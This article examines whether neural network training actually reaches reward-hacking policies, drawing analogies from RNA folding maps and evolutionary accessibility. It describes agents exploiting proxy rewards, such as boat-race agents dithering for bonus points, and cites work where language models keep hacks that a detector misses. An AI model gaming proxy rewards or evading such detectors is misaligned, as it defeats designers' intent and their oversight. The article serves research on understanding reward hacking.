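# Reachability of Reward-Hacking Policies in Neural Network Training

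## What it means for training to reach a reward-hacking policy

Reward hacking occurs when a learning system earns a high score through behaviour its designers did not want. The usual setting is reinforcement learning, in which a program acts in an environment, receives a numerical score, and changes to score higher in future. Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so they train the program on a stand-in called the proxy reward. The true reward is the score they would use if they could, and it is often never coded. A policy is the rule the program uses to choose its actions, and a reward-hacking policy collects proxy reward while scoring poorly on the true reward.

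A neural network could have a reward-hacking policy that training never reaches. Evolutionary biologists study a similar problem. A protein or a folded shape of RNA (the single-stranded relative of DNA) might serve an organism well, yet evolution may be unlikely to find it, and biologists have built measures of how easily evolution can find such structures. How far those measures apply to neural networks depends on what it means for training to reach a policy.

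### Weights, policies and gradients

A neural network turns an input into an output through rounds of multiplication and addition, with a simple non-linear function between rounds. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. A network for a small board game has thousands of weights, and a large language model has billions. Each setting of the weights is a point in parameter space, which has one dimension per weight. When the output is a probability for each available action, the network computes a policy. Many points produce the same policy. For example, swapping two internal units along with their connections gives a different point but doesn't change any output.

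Training needs a number that measures how well the network does, and the slope of that number with respect to each weight. The list of slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers an error, recomputes the slopes and repeats. In reinforcement learning the number is a reward, so the steps go uphill:

θ ← θ + η ∇J(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, J(θ) for the average proxy reward the policy collects per episode, and η for the step size.

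Policy-gradient methods estimate the gradient by sampling, because a video game or a human judge can't be differentiated. They run the current policy for some episodes and score each one. For every action a taken in a situation s, they compute ∇ log π(a|s), the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely, and multiply it by the score that followed. The average of these products estimates the gradient. Actions from high-scoring episodes become more probable, while an action that the policy never tried has no score and so adds nothing to the estimate.

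*Models Don't "Get Reward"*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, argues against saying that models "get" reward, because in plain policy-gradient training the network does not receive the reward as an input. The reward determines how the weights change between episodes, much as a breeder determines which dogs have puppies. Training may or may not produce a model that "wants" reward.

### The boat race

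Players of the video game CoastRunners understand the aim as finishing a boat race quickly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* explains that the game does not directly reward progress round the course, and an agent trained on the game's score steered its boat in circles, picking up bonus items. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) simplifies this case to a board small enough to analyse by hand.

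The board is a ring of eight tiles around a wall. Four tiles are corners, and each pair of neighboring corners has an arrow tile between them that points clockwise. The agent starts in a corner and moves one tile at a time for 100 steps. It gets 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the arrow's direction and loses 1 point on every step. The true score, which the agent never observes, is the winding number, or clockwise motion around the track minus counter-clockwise motion.

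A lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrows, so it earns 12 − 8 = 4. An agent can also step back and forth between an arrow tile and the corner behind it. Each round trip takes two steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1, so eight steps again earn 4. Over the full 100 steps, both policies earn 50, but the first completes twelve and a half laps and the second completes none.

Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms on the board, and both learned to dither. One was A2C, a policy-gradient method. The other was Rainbow, which learns to predict the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. Both used small networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. They trained each algorithm for a million steps from each of 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs.

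Dithering, or going back and forth over a single arrow, earns no more reward than sailing laps, so the height of the proxy reward cannot explain this result. Of the 65,536 policies that fix one of the four moves for each of the eight tiles, exactly one sails laps, and another 4,369 also collect the full 50 by dithering. In 4,096 of those, the agent dithers at the first arrow, and its choices on the other six tiles never matter. A count of policies is not a count of weight settings, and neither describes what an algorithm does, but with so many policies tied at 50, the maximum reward alone cannot predict the outcome.

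Researchers still use the boat race and its companion gridworlds. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) puts language models into the same gridworlds, and *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) has them play a 20-step version of the race. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues found a reward-hacking strategy in one of these gridworlds by searching the weights around a trained agent, as described in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026). Reward hacking also occurs outside gridworlds. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) studies language models trained with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several sampled answers to each prompt. With the paper's flawed rewards, ordinary GRPO converges to a high rate of hacking. Penalizing the hacks that a detector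 catches still leaves a high rate of the kind it misses.

### When a proxy can be hacked

A formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Take two reward functions and a set of policies, and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the average total that policy π earns under each. The pair is hackable on that set if it contains two policies π and π′ with

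J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy and a true reward form a hackable pair if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ increases the proxy reward and decreases the true reward. If no such two policies exist, the pair is unhackable. The boat race is hackable, even though perfect lapping and perfect dithering earn the same proxy reward. An agent that sails laps but bumps into a wall once per lap earns a proxy reward of about 35 in 100 steps and completes eleven laps. Switching from that policy to dithering raises the proxy reward to 50 and lowers the number of laps to zero.

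Their main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which means roughly that it includes some policy together with every sufficiently small change to that policy's action probabilities. A reward function is trivial if every policy in the set earns the same under it, and two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order. Under the theorem, any two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable on the set are equivalent on it. So if the proxy and the true reward are both non-trivial and rank any policies differently, the proxy is hackable.

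This follows from the geometry of visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits given less weight. Expected reward is the sum of these counts weighted by the rewards, so it is linear in the counts. Within an open set of policies, a small change in policy can shift the counts in any direction the environment permits. Unless both expected rewards rise in the same directions, some such change raises one and lowers the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a second proof, using the gradients of the two expected rewards in policy space. If the gradients point in different directions at any policy, a small step from there produces a hackable pair. If they point in the same direction wherever neither is zero, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

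The theorem also applies if we consider only policies that already score well on the proxy, or only those that act almost deterministically. This is because both sets contain open sets, as Skalse and colleagues show.

Finite sets of policies behave differently, as one of their examples shows. A robot may clean any of three rooms. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned, while the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. Among the eight possible choices of rooms, no change raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, so the pair is unhackable, although the two rewards are not equivalent. Allowing the robot to clean a room with some probability enlarges the set of policies and makes the same pair hackable. Switching from always cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic, one time in ten, raises the proxy from 0 to 0.1 and lowers the true reward from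 1 to 0.1.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects the general statement for finite sets of policies. If the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one straight line, then for any reward function there is a second, non-trivial reward function that is not equivalent to it but forms an unhackable pair with it. The original theorem required only two policies with different visit counts, which is not enough. With exactly two policies, any non-trivial second reward either ranks them the same way, and is equivalent, or reverses them, and is hackable.

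A network flexible enough to adjust its action probabilities separately in each situation can compute an open set of policies, and almost any proxy is hackable on such a set. But a training run passes through a finite list of weight settings, so it reaches only a finite list of policies, and the proxy might not misrank any of them. The theorem for finite sets shows that some suitable proxy exists for each list, but not that the designers' proxy is suitable. The designers also don't know the list before the run.

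Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability makes "no assumptions about the path" that optimisation takes through the space of policies, and they warn that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes could conceivably have a policy that solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty. That policy is enough to make the proxy hackable, though nobody expects training to pass through it. They suggest that later work weight each sequence of policies by the probability that optimisation encounters it. Most of the difficulty of the subject is in estimating that probability.

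### Four questions about one policy

The same gap came up in the comments under *Models Don't "Get Reward"*. The post had called it obvious that reinforcement learning exerts selection pressure towards a model whose internal goal correlates closely with reward. A commenter objected that this depends on which models are nearby in parameter space, because if the nearby ones earn little reward, no path leads to the high-scoring one. Another commenter worried that selection arguments often prove too much. The post's author replied that "selection pressure" had meant only that such a model would score highly, and that whether gradient descent is likely to reach it is an open question. An example circulating on the forum at the time was that a wolf with a sniper rifle would be very fit, but no series of mutations produces one.

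Taken literally, the objection applies better to wolves than to neural networks. If a policy's action probabilities vary smoothly with its weights, so does its average reward, and weights very close to a high-scoring setting score nearly as well. The obstacle therefore has to be a stretch of lower reward somewhere between the starting point and the target.

Others in the thread doubted that such obstacles matter equally everywhere. One suggested that in supervised learning, where a network imitates fixed examples, there are so many dimensions that some direction always leads out of a poor region. The same commenter suggested, less confidently, that reinforcement learning depends more on its history, because each update changes which episodes the policy generates next. The commenter offered no experiment for either claim. Another commenter said that when two policies earn equal reward, as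 in the boat race, training is less likely to find the one whose slightly less competent versions do very badly.

It helps to break the dispute into four questions, in order of how much they ask of training.

A reward-hacking policy exists for a network if some setting of the weights computes it. This condition is usually easy to satisfy, so meeting it is little evidence that training will reach the policy. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes the policies that a method can represent from those that a particular optimiser discovers within its budget. A language model ordinarily gives every finite string of text some positive probability, so nearly any behaviour is possible for it, including behaviour too unlikely to appear in any practical number of samples.

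The question here is whether a path leads to a reward-hacking policy. A path is a continuous route through parameter space, from a stated starting point, along which the proxy reward never falls.

Even if a path of rising proxy reward leads to a hack, training may not follow it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) considers an automatic checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers, and models training as gradient ascent with infinitely small steps and no sampling noise. The proxy reward then changes at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient, which is never negative, so training always follows a path of rising proxy reward. Yet the share of accepted answers that are hacks can grow, shrink or stay the same along the way. Biologists also distinguish between a peak that evolution can reach and one that it will reach. In the model of evolving drug resistance in *Predictable properties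 of fitness landscapes induced by adaptational tradeoffs*, every fitness peak is accessible from the original strain over a range of drug concentrations, but when there are several peaks, the probability that evolution reaches the highest one is still below one. Real training can also depart from rising paths, since noise and large steps may carry it across a dip in proxy reward, so the lack of a rising path to a policy is evidence but not proof that training won't find it.

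A path to a target can exist but take too long to find to be of practical use. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* proves that, under certain conditions, the expected time for evolution to discover a target grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, even from a start only a few steps away. One of its cases is a broad peak in an otherwise flat fitness landscape, where selection gives no guidance until the search reaches the peak.

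A claim that a policy is reachable therefore has to specify a training procedure, a starting point and a budget. In the boat race, A2C can reach dithering within a million steps, starting from a small network with random weights. Lapping earns the same reward, but this does not establish whether it is reachable in the same way.

### The vocabulary of evolution beside that of training

Biologists who study findability distinguish the genotype, an inherited sequence, from the phenotype, the trait it produces. The distinction carries over fairly directly.

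| Evolution | Training |
|---|---|
| Genotype, such as an RNA sequence | Weights |
| Phenotype, such as the folded shape | Policy |
| Mutation | Update to the weights |
| Fitness | Proxy reward |

In both columns, many settings of the first row produce the same item in the second. Change acts on the setting, but success depends on what the setting produces. This shared structure is the main reason to expect the biologists' measures to apply to neural network training at all. Three differences limit how far they apply.

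An RNA molecule of 100 letters, drawn from an alphabet of four, has exactly 300 neighbours one substitution away, and a computer can examine them all. Neural network weights are continuous, so a point in parameter space has infinitely many neighbours, and "one step away" is meaningful only for a stated step length.

Evolution works on a population, whereas ordinary gradient training moves a single network. Some members of a population can carry a harmful mutation for a while and then acquire a second one that makes the combination useful, but a single network has no other members to fall back on while it does this. The difference shrinks when mutations are rare. *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* describes evolution in that regime as a succession of temporarily fittest types, which in a complicated landscape is likely to end on a local peak rather than the highest one. That is close to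 a single point climbing the landscape, though the mathematical results behind the claim about local peaks hold for particular random models.

Mutations arise without regard to their benefit and selection acts on them afterwards, whereas the direction of a gradient step is set before the step is taken. A gradient step can follow a single useful direction among billions that blind mutation would almost never hit, but it can also miss many better points that the local slope does not indicate. Counting the better points nearby is therefore informative for a blind search but may mislead for a directed one. Chance still plays a role in policy-gradient training because actions are sampled, so the quality of the direction depends on the sampled episodes.

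Fitness and reward also have different origins. The forum post *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* likens training to breeding dogs from wolves, because designers choose the texts, reward models and environments that shape a language model. A breeder can change the selection criterion partway through, as a designer does when patching a reward after finding a hack. Reward may then decrease along a training path where it used to increase.

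## How RNA sequences map to shapes, and which shapes evolution finds first

Biologists who study which phenotypes evolution can find often start with RNA because a single molecule has both a genotype, the sequence that enzymes can copy, and a phenotype, the folded shape that selection can act on. For short molecules, a computer can predict the shape of every possible sequence. Researchers use the resulting table, called the RNA folding map, to count the possible shapes and then simulate which ones an evolving population finds.

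### How a sequence folds

RNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide, labelled A, C, G and U. Nucleotides in different parts of the chain can bond in pairs: A with U, G with C and, more weakly, G with U. Several pairs in a row make a stem, and the unpaired stretches make loops. Here, "shape" means the molecule's secondary structure, which is the list of positions that pair up. The secondary structure doesn't specify the full three-dimensional form but strongly influences it.

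A string of brackets and dots can represent an RNA's shape. Matching brackets mark paired positions, and dots mark unpaired ones. For example, `((((....))))` represents a hairpin of twelve nucleotides, with a stem of four pairs and a loop of four nucleotides.

A sequence can fold in many ways, and the most stable fold is the one with the lowest free energy. Stems lower the free energy and loops raise it, so a stem has to be long enough to offset the energy added by the loop it encloses. Folding programs search for the most stable fold by first finding the best folds of short stretches, then combining them into the best fold of the whole chain.

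The predictions are imperfect. Dingle, Schaper and Louis (2015), in *The structure of the genotype-phenotype map*, cite a test in which one such program correctly predicted about 73% of the base pairs in a database of known RNAs. Most of these programs also miss folds in which pairs cross. García-Galindo, Ahnert and Martin (2023), in *The non-deterministic genotype–phenotype map of RNA secondary structure*, point out that a map with one shape per sequence ignores that real molecules can move between several shapes. Such errors matter less for counting shapes than for predicting a particular molecule's shape. Fontana and Schuster (1998) say in *Shaping Space* that the main statistical features of the map persist when the energy parameters change, and even when the rule that picks the fold changes.

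Many sequences share a shape because the shape restricts only some of the letters. In the hairpin above, each pair can be any of six ordered combinations (AU, UA, GC, CG, GU, UG), and each loop position can be any of the four letters. That allows 6⁴ × 4⁴ = 331,776 sequences, about 2% of the 16.8 million sequences of length 12. Some of these fold into a more stable shape instead, but a mutation in the hairpin's loop often leaves the shape unchanged.

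### A few common shapes and many rare ones

The frequency of a shape is the share of all sequences that fold into it. Schuster, Fontana and colleagues (1994), in *From Sequences to Shapes and Back*, found that frequencies are very uneven, with relatively few common shapes and many rare ones.

The complete map for length 20 shows how unevenly sequences are distributed among shapes. The 4²⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) sequences fold into 11,219 shapes, and about a third of them fold into the open chain, which has no base pairs. According to *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts*, 95% of the sequences fold into a tenth of the shapes. A typical shape has on the order of 100,000 sequences, while the most common shape with any base pairs has around ten billion. An even split would give each shape about 98 million.

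Manrubia and Cuesta (2017), in *Distribution of genotype network sizes in sequence-to-structure genotype-phenotype maps*, explain the unevenness with a series of simplified maps. In the simplest one, a phenotype depends on the exact letters at ℓ constrained positions in a sequence of length L, and the other L − ℓ positions are free. With four letters, there are 4^ℓ such phenotypes, each compatible with up to 4^(L−ℓ) genotypes. For a sequence of length 12, four constrained positions give 256 phenotypes with up to 65,536 genotypes each, while eight give 65,536 phenotypes with up to 256 genotypes each. Phenotypes with large sets of genotypes are therefore far fewer than those with small sets.

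In this model, every extra constraint divides a phenotype's frequency by four, so simple phenotypes, meaning those that take few constraints to specify, are more common. This tendency is called simplicity bias, and researchers have looked for a counterpart in the functions that neural networks compute. RNA shows a looser version of this bias. Dingle and colleagues found that shapes with more stems tend to have fewer sequences. At length 55, a randomly chosen shape has about ten stems, while a randomly chosen sequence folds into a shape with three or four.

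In RNA, unlike in the simplest model, the order of paired and unpaired positions also matters. Many arrangements have the same number of constrained positions, and each counts as a separate shape. Schuster and colleagues had described shape frequencies with a generalized Zipf's law, under which frequency falls roughly as a power of a shape's rank. Manrubia and Cuesta show that the many possible arrangements instead lead to a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the frequencies follow a bell curve.

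### Connected sets of sequences

The number of sequences that fold into a shape does not show whether a population can move among them. The relevant unit is the neutral component (a "neutral network" in older texts), a set of sequences that share a shape and are linked by single mutations that leave it unchanged. Schuster and colleagues found that for common shapes these sets extend across sequence space, so two sequences can fold into the same shape while having little else in common.

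The sequences that fold into one shape can form several separate components. Single mutations can change a G–C pair in a stem to G–U and then to A–U while keeping it paired, but they can't change it to C–G without breaking the pair along the way. The possible pairs therefore fall into two groups that single mutations can't connect without breaking the pair, and the sequences for a hairpin with four pairs can form as many as 2⁴ = 16 components. Fontana and Schuster allow steps of one or two mutations when they describe the sets as connected, and a double mutation can replace both letters of a pair at once.

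Any sequence of length 100 is also within about 15 mutations of a sequence that folds into any given common shape, a property called shape space covering. This partly answers an old objection to evolution by the biologist Frank Salisbury, who argued that useful sequences are too rare among the vast number of possible ones for mutation to find them. John Maynard Smith replied that neutral mutations link sequences into networks that a population can explore.

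*On the networked architecture of genotype spaces* (Aguirre, Catalán and colleagues, 2018), a review, describes the same features in computer models of protein folding, gene regulation and metabolism. But shape space covering only limits how many letters differ between two sequences. Fitness may fall along the path between them, and a random search of everything within 15 mutations would take far too long.

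### Which shapes are near which

Two shapes can look alike even though mutation rarely turns one into the other. Fontana and Schuster therefore define closeness by mutation. Shape b is accessible from shape a if at least one sequence that folds into a has a single-letter mutant that folds into b. One such sequence among billions is enough for b to be accessible, but they call b near a only if a large share of the sequences that fold into a have such a mutant.

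They tested the idea on the cloverleaf shape of transfer RNA, a molecule that cells use to build proteins. Their sequences were 76 nucleotides long, so each had 228 single-letter mutants. They generated 2,199 sequences that fold into the cloverleaf and folded all 501,372 of their mutants. About 28% kept the cloverleaf. The rest folded into 141,907 different shapes, most of which appeared very rarely. Only about 30 shapes were common, and nearly all of those differed from the cloverleaf by a single base pair.

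The exception was a shape with three separate hairpins, left when the cloverleaf loses the stem that holds its arms together. It appeared in the neighbourhoods of 52% of the cloverleaf sequences, but none of the 501,600 mutants of three-hairpin sequences folded into a cloverleaf. Nearness need not be mutual, because one mutation can easily destroy a weak stem but can create a long one only if the two strands already match almost everywhere.

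A transition from one shape to another is continuous if it can go through a series of shapes, each near the one before it. Lengthening a stem one pair at a time is continuous. Fontana and Schuster found two kinds of discontinuous transition. In one, a long stem has to form in a single step, because a shorter stem would be too weak to offset the energy penalty of its loop. In the other, the bases in a stem's two strands switch to new pairing partners, for instance when the strands slide along each other. The shapes `((((....))))` and `.((((...))))` differ at only two positions, but they have no pair in common, and the whole stem has to shift at once.

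These definitions helped explain a simulation in which about 1,000 RNA sequences replicated with one copying error per thousand nucleotides. A sequence replicated faster the more its shape resembled the cloverleaf. Average fitness improved quickly at first, then stayed flat for long periods between jumps. Each jump came with or shortly after a discontinuous transition. During the flat periods, the population drifted through sequences of equal fitness until it reached one from which a single mutation could trigger such a transition. When Fontana and Schuster changed how they measured resemblance to the target, a different kind of discontinuous transition became common, but fitness still alternated between flat periods and jumps.

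They also tried an alphabet of only G and C, with the same target and the same rule that rewarded partial resemblance, so selection still favoured the cloverleaf. They could easily design sequences that fold into it, but extensive simulations failed to evolve anything close to it. With two letters, any mutation in a stem breaks a pair, which leaves the population little room to drift.

### Robustness and evolvability

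If neutral drift helps a population find new shapes, then mutations that leave the shape unchanged are useful to evolution. A phenotype is robust if many mutations leave it unchanged. But one might expect robustness to reduce the supply of new variants. Wagner (2008), in *Robustness and evolvability*, used RNA to resolve this apparent paradox by separating the robustness of a single sequence from that of a shape.

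For a single sequence, there is a trade-off between keeping its shape when mutated and having many new shapes one mutation away. A sequence of length 20 has 60 single-letter mutants. If 40 of them keep the shape, at most 20 new shapes can be one mutation away, and if 55 keep it, at most five can.

For a shape as a whole, the relation reverses. Evolvability here is the number of different phenotypes one mutation away from a neutral component. *A tractable genotype–phenotype map modelling the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure* gives a geometric explanation. When more mutations are neutral, the component spreads further through sequence space and has more surface, so it borders on more shapes. A population can move along the component without losing fitness, and the shapes one mutation away differ from place to place.

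One component of the length-20 map contains 460,557,583 sequences, all with the third most common shape. It borders on 8,638 other shapes, 77% of all the shapes in the map, whereas any single sequence in it can border on at most 60.

Wagner's result describes how the map is arranged, not how a population moves through it. Evolvability also counts every bordering shape equally, even though a population would take far longer to find a shape next to one sequence in the component than a shape next to all of them.

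### How long a shape takes to appear

Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, replace that count with a probability. Suppose that a whole population has shape q, and write φ(p,q) for the chance that a random single-letter mutation of a random sequence with shape q produces shape p:

φ(p,q) = (1/N_q) Σ (share of the mutants of g that have shape p)

The sum runs over all N_q sequences g that fold into q. φ(q,q) is the robustness of q. For a shape with several components, Schaper and Louis calculate φ separately for each component.

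Single mutations are reversible, so the number of links from the sequences of q to those of p is the same in both directions. It follows that

N_q φ(p,q) = N_p φ(q,p)

If shape p has a thousand times as many sequences as shape q, a mutation from q to p is a thousand times as likely as one from p to q. The cloverleaf and the three-hairpin shape fit this rule. The three-hairpin shape has many more sequences, and a mutation from the cloverleaf to it is much more likely than the reverse.

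If sequences were assigned to shapes at random, φ(p,q) would almost equal the frequency of p, whatever the starting shape. In real RNA the two are roughly proportional, but with a lot of scatter. For the component of 460 million sequences, φ is zero for 2,580 shapes, some of them quite common overall. A shape's overall frequency therefore gives a first estimate of how often mutation will produce it, but the local value φ gives a better one.

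The time to discovery follows in a few steps. Let N be the size of the population, L the length of the sequence and μ the chance that any one letter mutates in a generation. If mutations are rare enough that double mutants can be ignored, each generation contains about NLμ mutants. A share φ(p,q) of them have shape p, so on average NLμφ(p,q) individuals with that shape appear per generation. The chance that none appears in T generations is about e^(−NLμφT). Setting it to one half gives the median discovery time:

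T = ln 2 / (NLμ φ(p,q))

In a population of 10,000 with 20-letter sequences and a mutation rate of one in 10,000, a shape with φ = 0.001 appears in about 35 generations, while one with φ = 0.000000001 takes about 35 million.

This version assumes a varied population, with many mutants in each generation. When NLμ is far below one, nearly all individuals carry the same sequence, so extra copies do little to widen the search. New neighbours come within reach only after a neutral mutation spreads through the population. In a large population of this kind, 3Lρ replaces N in the formula, where ρ is the robustness of q. The discovery time is still proportional to 1/φ.

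Schaper and Louis tested the theory with a population of 100 RNA sequences of length 20, starting in the large component described above. Only sequences with the original shape could reproduce, so the population drifted through the component while producing mutants with neighbouring shapes. The most frequent of these shapes appeared after about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, more than 42% of the shapes one mutation away from the component had still not appeared. They estimate that finding all of them would take over ten trillion generations.

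Discovery was slower than the formula predicts because similar sequences tend to have similar neighbours, so drifting a short distance turns up few new shapes. Applying the same correction factor to every shape accounts for most of the gap. Shapes with nearly equal φ still differed about tenfold in discovery time, but that is small compared with a range of ten orders of magnitude.

### When the frequent shape beats the fitter one

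Discovery time matters most when two improvements compete. Schaper and Louis chose three shapes of length 12: a starting shape q and two fitter shapes, p1 and p2. Mutations from q produce p1 with probability 0.067 and p2 with probability 0.0015, so p1 arises about 45 times as often. No single mutation leads from p1 to p2 or back.

They started 1,000 individuals on q and ran the simulation until one of the two shapes had taken over. They gave p1 a fitness advantage of 0.2% and varied p2's advantage from 0.2% upwards. The more frequent shape was much more likely to take over, even when the other was much fitter. They call this "the arrival of the frequent".

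This happens because sequences with shape q have many more mutants with shape p1 than with shape p2. A sequence of length 12 has 36 single-letter mutants. For a sequence with shape q, on average more than two of these have shape p1, while at most about one such sequence in twenty has any mutant with shape p2. When mutations are rare, the population usually has to drift for some time before a single mutation can produce p2, and by then p1 may have taken over. Until p2 appears, its large advantage has no effect, because selection cannot favour a shape that no individual has.

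A single beneficial mutant in a population of this kind often dies out by chance. By a standard estimate, the probability that its descendants take over is roughly twice its fitness advantage, as long as that advantage is small. When mutations are rare, the chance of winning is therefore roughly proportional to φ times the fitness advantage, so p2 would need about 45 times the advantage of p1 for even odds. If anything, this understates the advantage p2 needs, because a large population stays at one sequence long enough to produce each of its mutants many times, so p1 tends to arise in bursts and gets repeated chances to spread.

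Once p1 has taken over, p2 becomes harder to reach. The two are separate fitness peaks, so the population would have to pass through less fit shapes to get from p1 to p2.

More mutation weakens the effect because p2 appears regularly in a varied population, so selection can act on its higher fitness. But p2 is less robust than p1, so more of its offspring carry harmful mutations. At high mutation rates this can cancel a modest fitness advantage, an outcome biologists call the survival of the flattest.

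In a changing environment, a population will probably find the fittest shape if conditions stay the same for much longer than that shape's discovery time. If they change sooner, another shape may become the fittest before the first has appeared.

The example separates the four questions that apply to a reward-hacking policy. Both p1 and p2 exist, and each can be reached in a single improving step from some sequences with shape q, all of which are equally fit. Yet the population usually moves to p1, because p2 takes longer to appear. Counting the peaks, or the paths up to them, would not show this. The numbers apply only to blind mutation, and a common policy need not have the same advantage in gradient training.

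### Random sequences and natural RNA

Simulations of short molecules cannot show whether frequency has shaped real organisms. Dingle and colleagues looked for its effects in natural non-coding RNA, which functions directly as RNA instead of carrying instructions for a protein. They took sequences of 20 to 126 nucleotides from a database of functional RNAs.

Folding every sequence of such lengths is impossible. Single copies of every possible strand of length 126 would together weigh more than the observable universe. The researchers therefore drew random sequences, folded each one, and estimated how many other sequences share its shape. They used between 5,000 and 20,000 random sequences for most lengths, and 1,000 for length 126. At length 20, where the exact answers are known, the estimates closely matched them except for the rarer shapes.

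They then compared natural RNA with two baselines. The first is the shape that a random sequence folds into, which is usually a common one. The second is a shape picked at random, with every possible shape equally likely. At length 126, about 10^51.5 sequences fold into a typical shape of the first kind and about 10^38.6 into a typical shape of the second, a difference of about thirteen orders of magnitude. Natural RNA could in principle have fallen between the two baselines or outside them.

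Natural RNA matched the first baseline, random sequences, almost exactly in how many sequences share its shapes, in the number of stems and in robustness to mutation. It was far from the second baseline on all three. At length 55 there are about four trillion possible shapes, and about three-quarters of the shapes found in nature are among the most common 0.1%.

Most of these comparisons use the same folding software on both sides, so an error in the software could make the two sides agree artificially. Dingle and colleagues therefore also examined 214 shapes that other researchers had determined by experiment. For most of them, the number of stems was within one standard deviation of the average for random sequences.

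Their best-known example is the hammerhead ribozyme, an RNA molecule that cuts itself. It occurs in all the major branches of life, and it emerged repeatedly when researchers selected random RNA strands in the laboratory for the ability to cut themselves. It has three stems, close to the average for a random sequence of its length, and its shape is about as common as those that random sequences usually produce. Dingle and colleagues suggest that evolution keeps finding it because it is easy to find, not necessarily because it is the best design, and that many other self-cutting ribozymes may exist among the shapes that evolution is unlikely to reach.

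### Whether selection can override frequency

One objection is that selection, not frequency, decides which variants survive, and that a large enough fitness advantage will outweigh any difference in frequency. On this view, natural RNA might resemble random RNA because its shape has little effect on fitness and selection acts on other traits.

Dingle and colleagues reply that shape does affect what these molecules do. They repeated the comparison at lengths 55 and 126 with smaller sets of RNAs whose shape is known to be important, and the match with random sequences remained. They propose that many shapes are good enough for a given function, so evolution tends to use a common one and selection then improves the details of the sequence within that shape. Natural RNAs have slightly more base pairs than random ones, which suggests selection for stability.

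This is a good answer where many shapes would work. It is weaker where only a rare shape would work, because a database of natural molecules lists only what evolution has found. The absence of rare shapes could mean that they never arose, or that they arose but weren't useful.

The cloverleaf simulation shows how selection can lead a population to one particular shape. Fontana and Schuster made the replication rate depend on d, the number of positions at which a shape differs from the target:

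rate = 1 / (0.01 + d/76)

A shape that differs at 40 positions replicates at a rate of about 1.9, one that differs at 20 at about 3.7, and the cloverleaf itself at 100. Each partial improvement raised the replication rate, so the population never had to find the whole target at once. In Schaper and Louis's length-20 runs, no new shape could reproduce, and frequency alone determined which shapes appeared and when.

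How much a shape's frequency matters therefore depends on whether the intermediate steps towards it increase fitness. A proxy reward that rises a little with each step towards a hack can guide training to a rare policy, much as the graded fitness guided the population to the cloverleaf. If the reward doesn't rise until the hack is complete, training has to find the hack by chance, and how often that happens matters much more.

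Dingle and colleagues suggest searching artificially for ribozymes among the shapes that evolution is unlikely to have produced. If rare shapes could cut RNA as well as the hammerhead ribozyme does, that would be direct evidence that they are missing from nature because mutations never produced them.

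## When a path of rising fitness exists

A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every genotype. A peak is a genotype, or a connected set of equally fit genotypes, with no fitter genotype one mutation away. When the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced fitness landscapes in 1932, he worried that evolution would get stuck. In a passage quoted in *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023), he wrote that selection "will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", while innumerable other peaks may be higher.

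An accessible path is a series of single mutations along which fitness never falls. Populations follow such paths when selection is strong and mutations are so rare that each one spreads or dies out before the next appears. Some researchers require fitness to rise at every step, but those who study RNA and protein maps usually allow neutral steps.

A bacterial enzyme shows how selection narrows the choice of path. Five mutations together make the enzyme far better at protecting the bacterium from an antibiotic. Weinreich and colleagues built all 32 combinations of these mutations and measured the resistance each one gave. They found that only 18 of the 120 possible orders raise resistance at every step (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026, *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*). In the other orders, at least one mutation occurs before the others that make it useful. A landscape without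 neutral mutations can have more than one peak only if some pairs of mutations each change whether the other helps or harms, as when either one alone is harmful but the two together help.

### Searching for a path

In 2022, Greenbury, Louis and Ahnert measured how often accessible paths exist. They used computer models that assign a phenotype to each sequence: RNA folding at lengths 12 and 15, several simplified models of protein folding, and a model of proteins assembling from smaller parts. They gave every phenotype a random fitness between 0 and 1, then picked a starting phenotype and a target at random and raised the target's fitness to 1. From a random sequence with the starting phenotype, their program visited every neighbour of equal or higher fitness, then the neighbours of those, until it found the target or ran out of sequences. They estimated navigability, the probability that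 an accessible path exists, as the share of searches that found the target.

Navigability was above 0.6 in all but two of the maps. Those two were protein models in which the chain may fold into any shape on a grid, and their navigability was 0.013 or less. Failed phenotypes, such as an RNA with no base pairs or a protein with no single most stable fold, had a fitness of zero. Navigability tended to be lower in maps where more sequences failed.

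To find out why paths were so common, the three researchers swapped phenotypes between randomly chosen sequences. This kept each phenotype's frequency but broke up its neutral components. Navigability fell to about 0.38 for 12-letter RNA, and from 0.67 to zero in a protein model confined to a small cube. So high frequency alone does not explain navigability in these maps. It also matters that sequences with the same phenotype are neighbours, which lets a population move among them without losing fitness.

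For natural RNA shapes of 20 to 40 letters, nearly every completed search found a path. Without neutral steps, the share fell to between 27% and 63%. For shapes longer than 30 letters, more searches hit the computing limit and were left out of the estimate, which could bias it.

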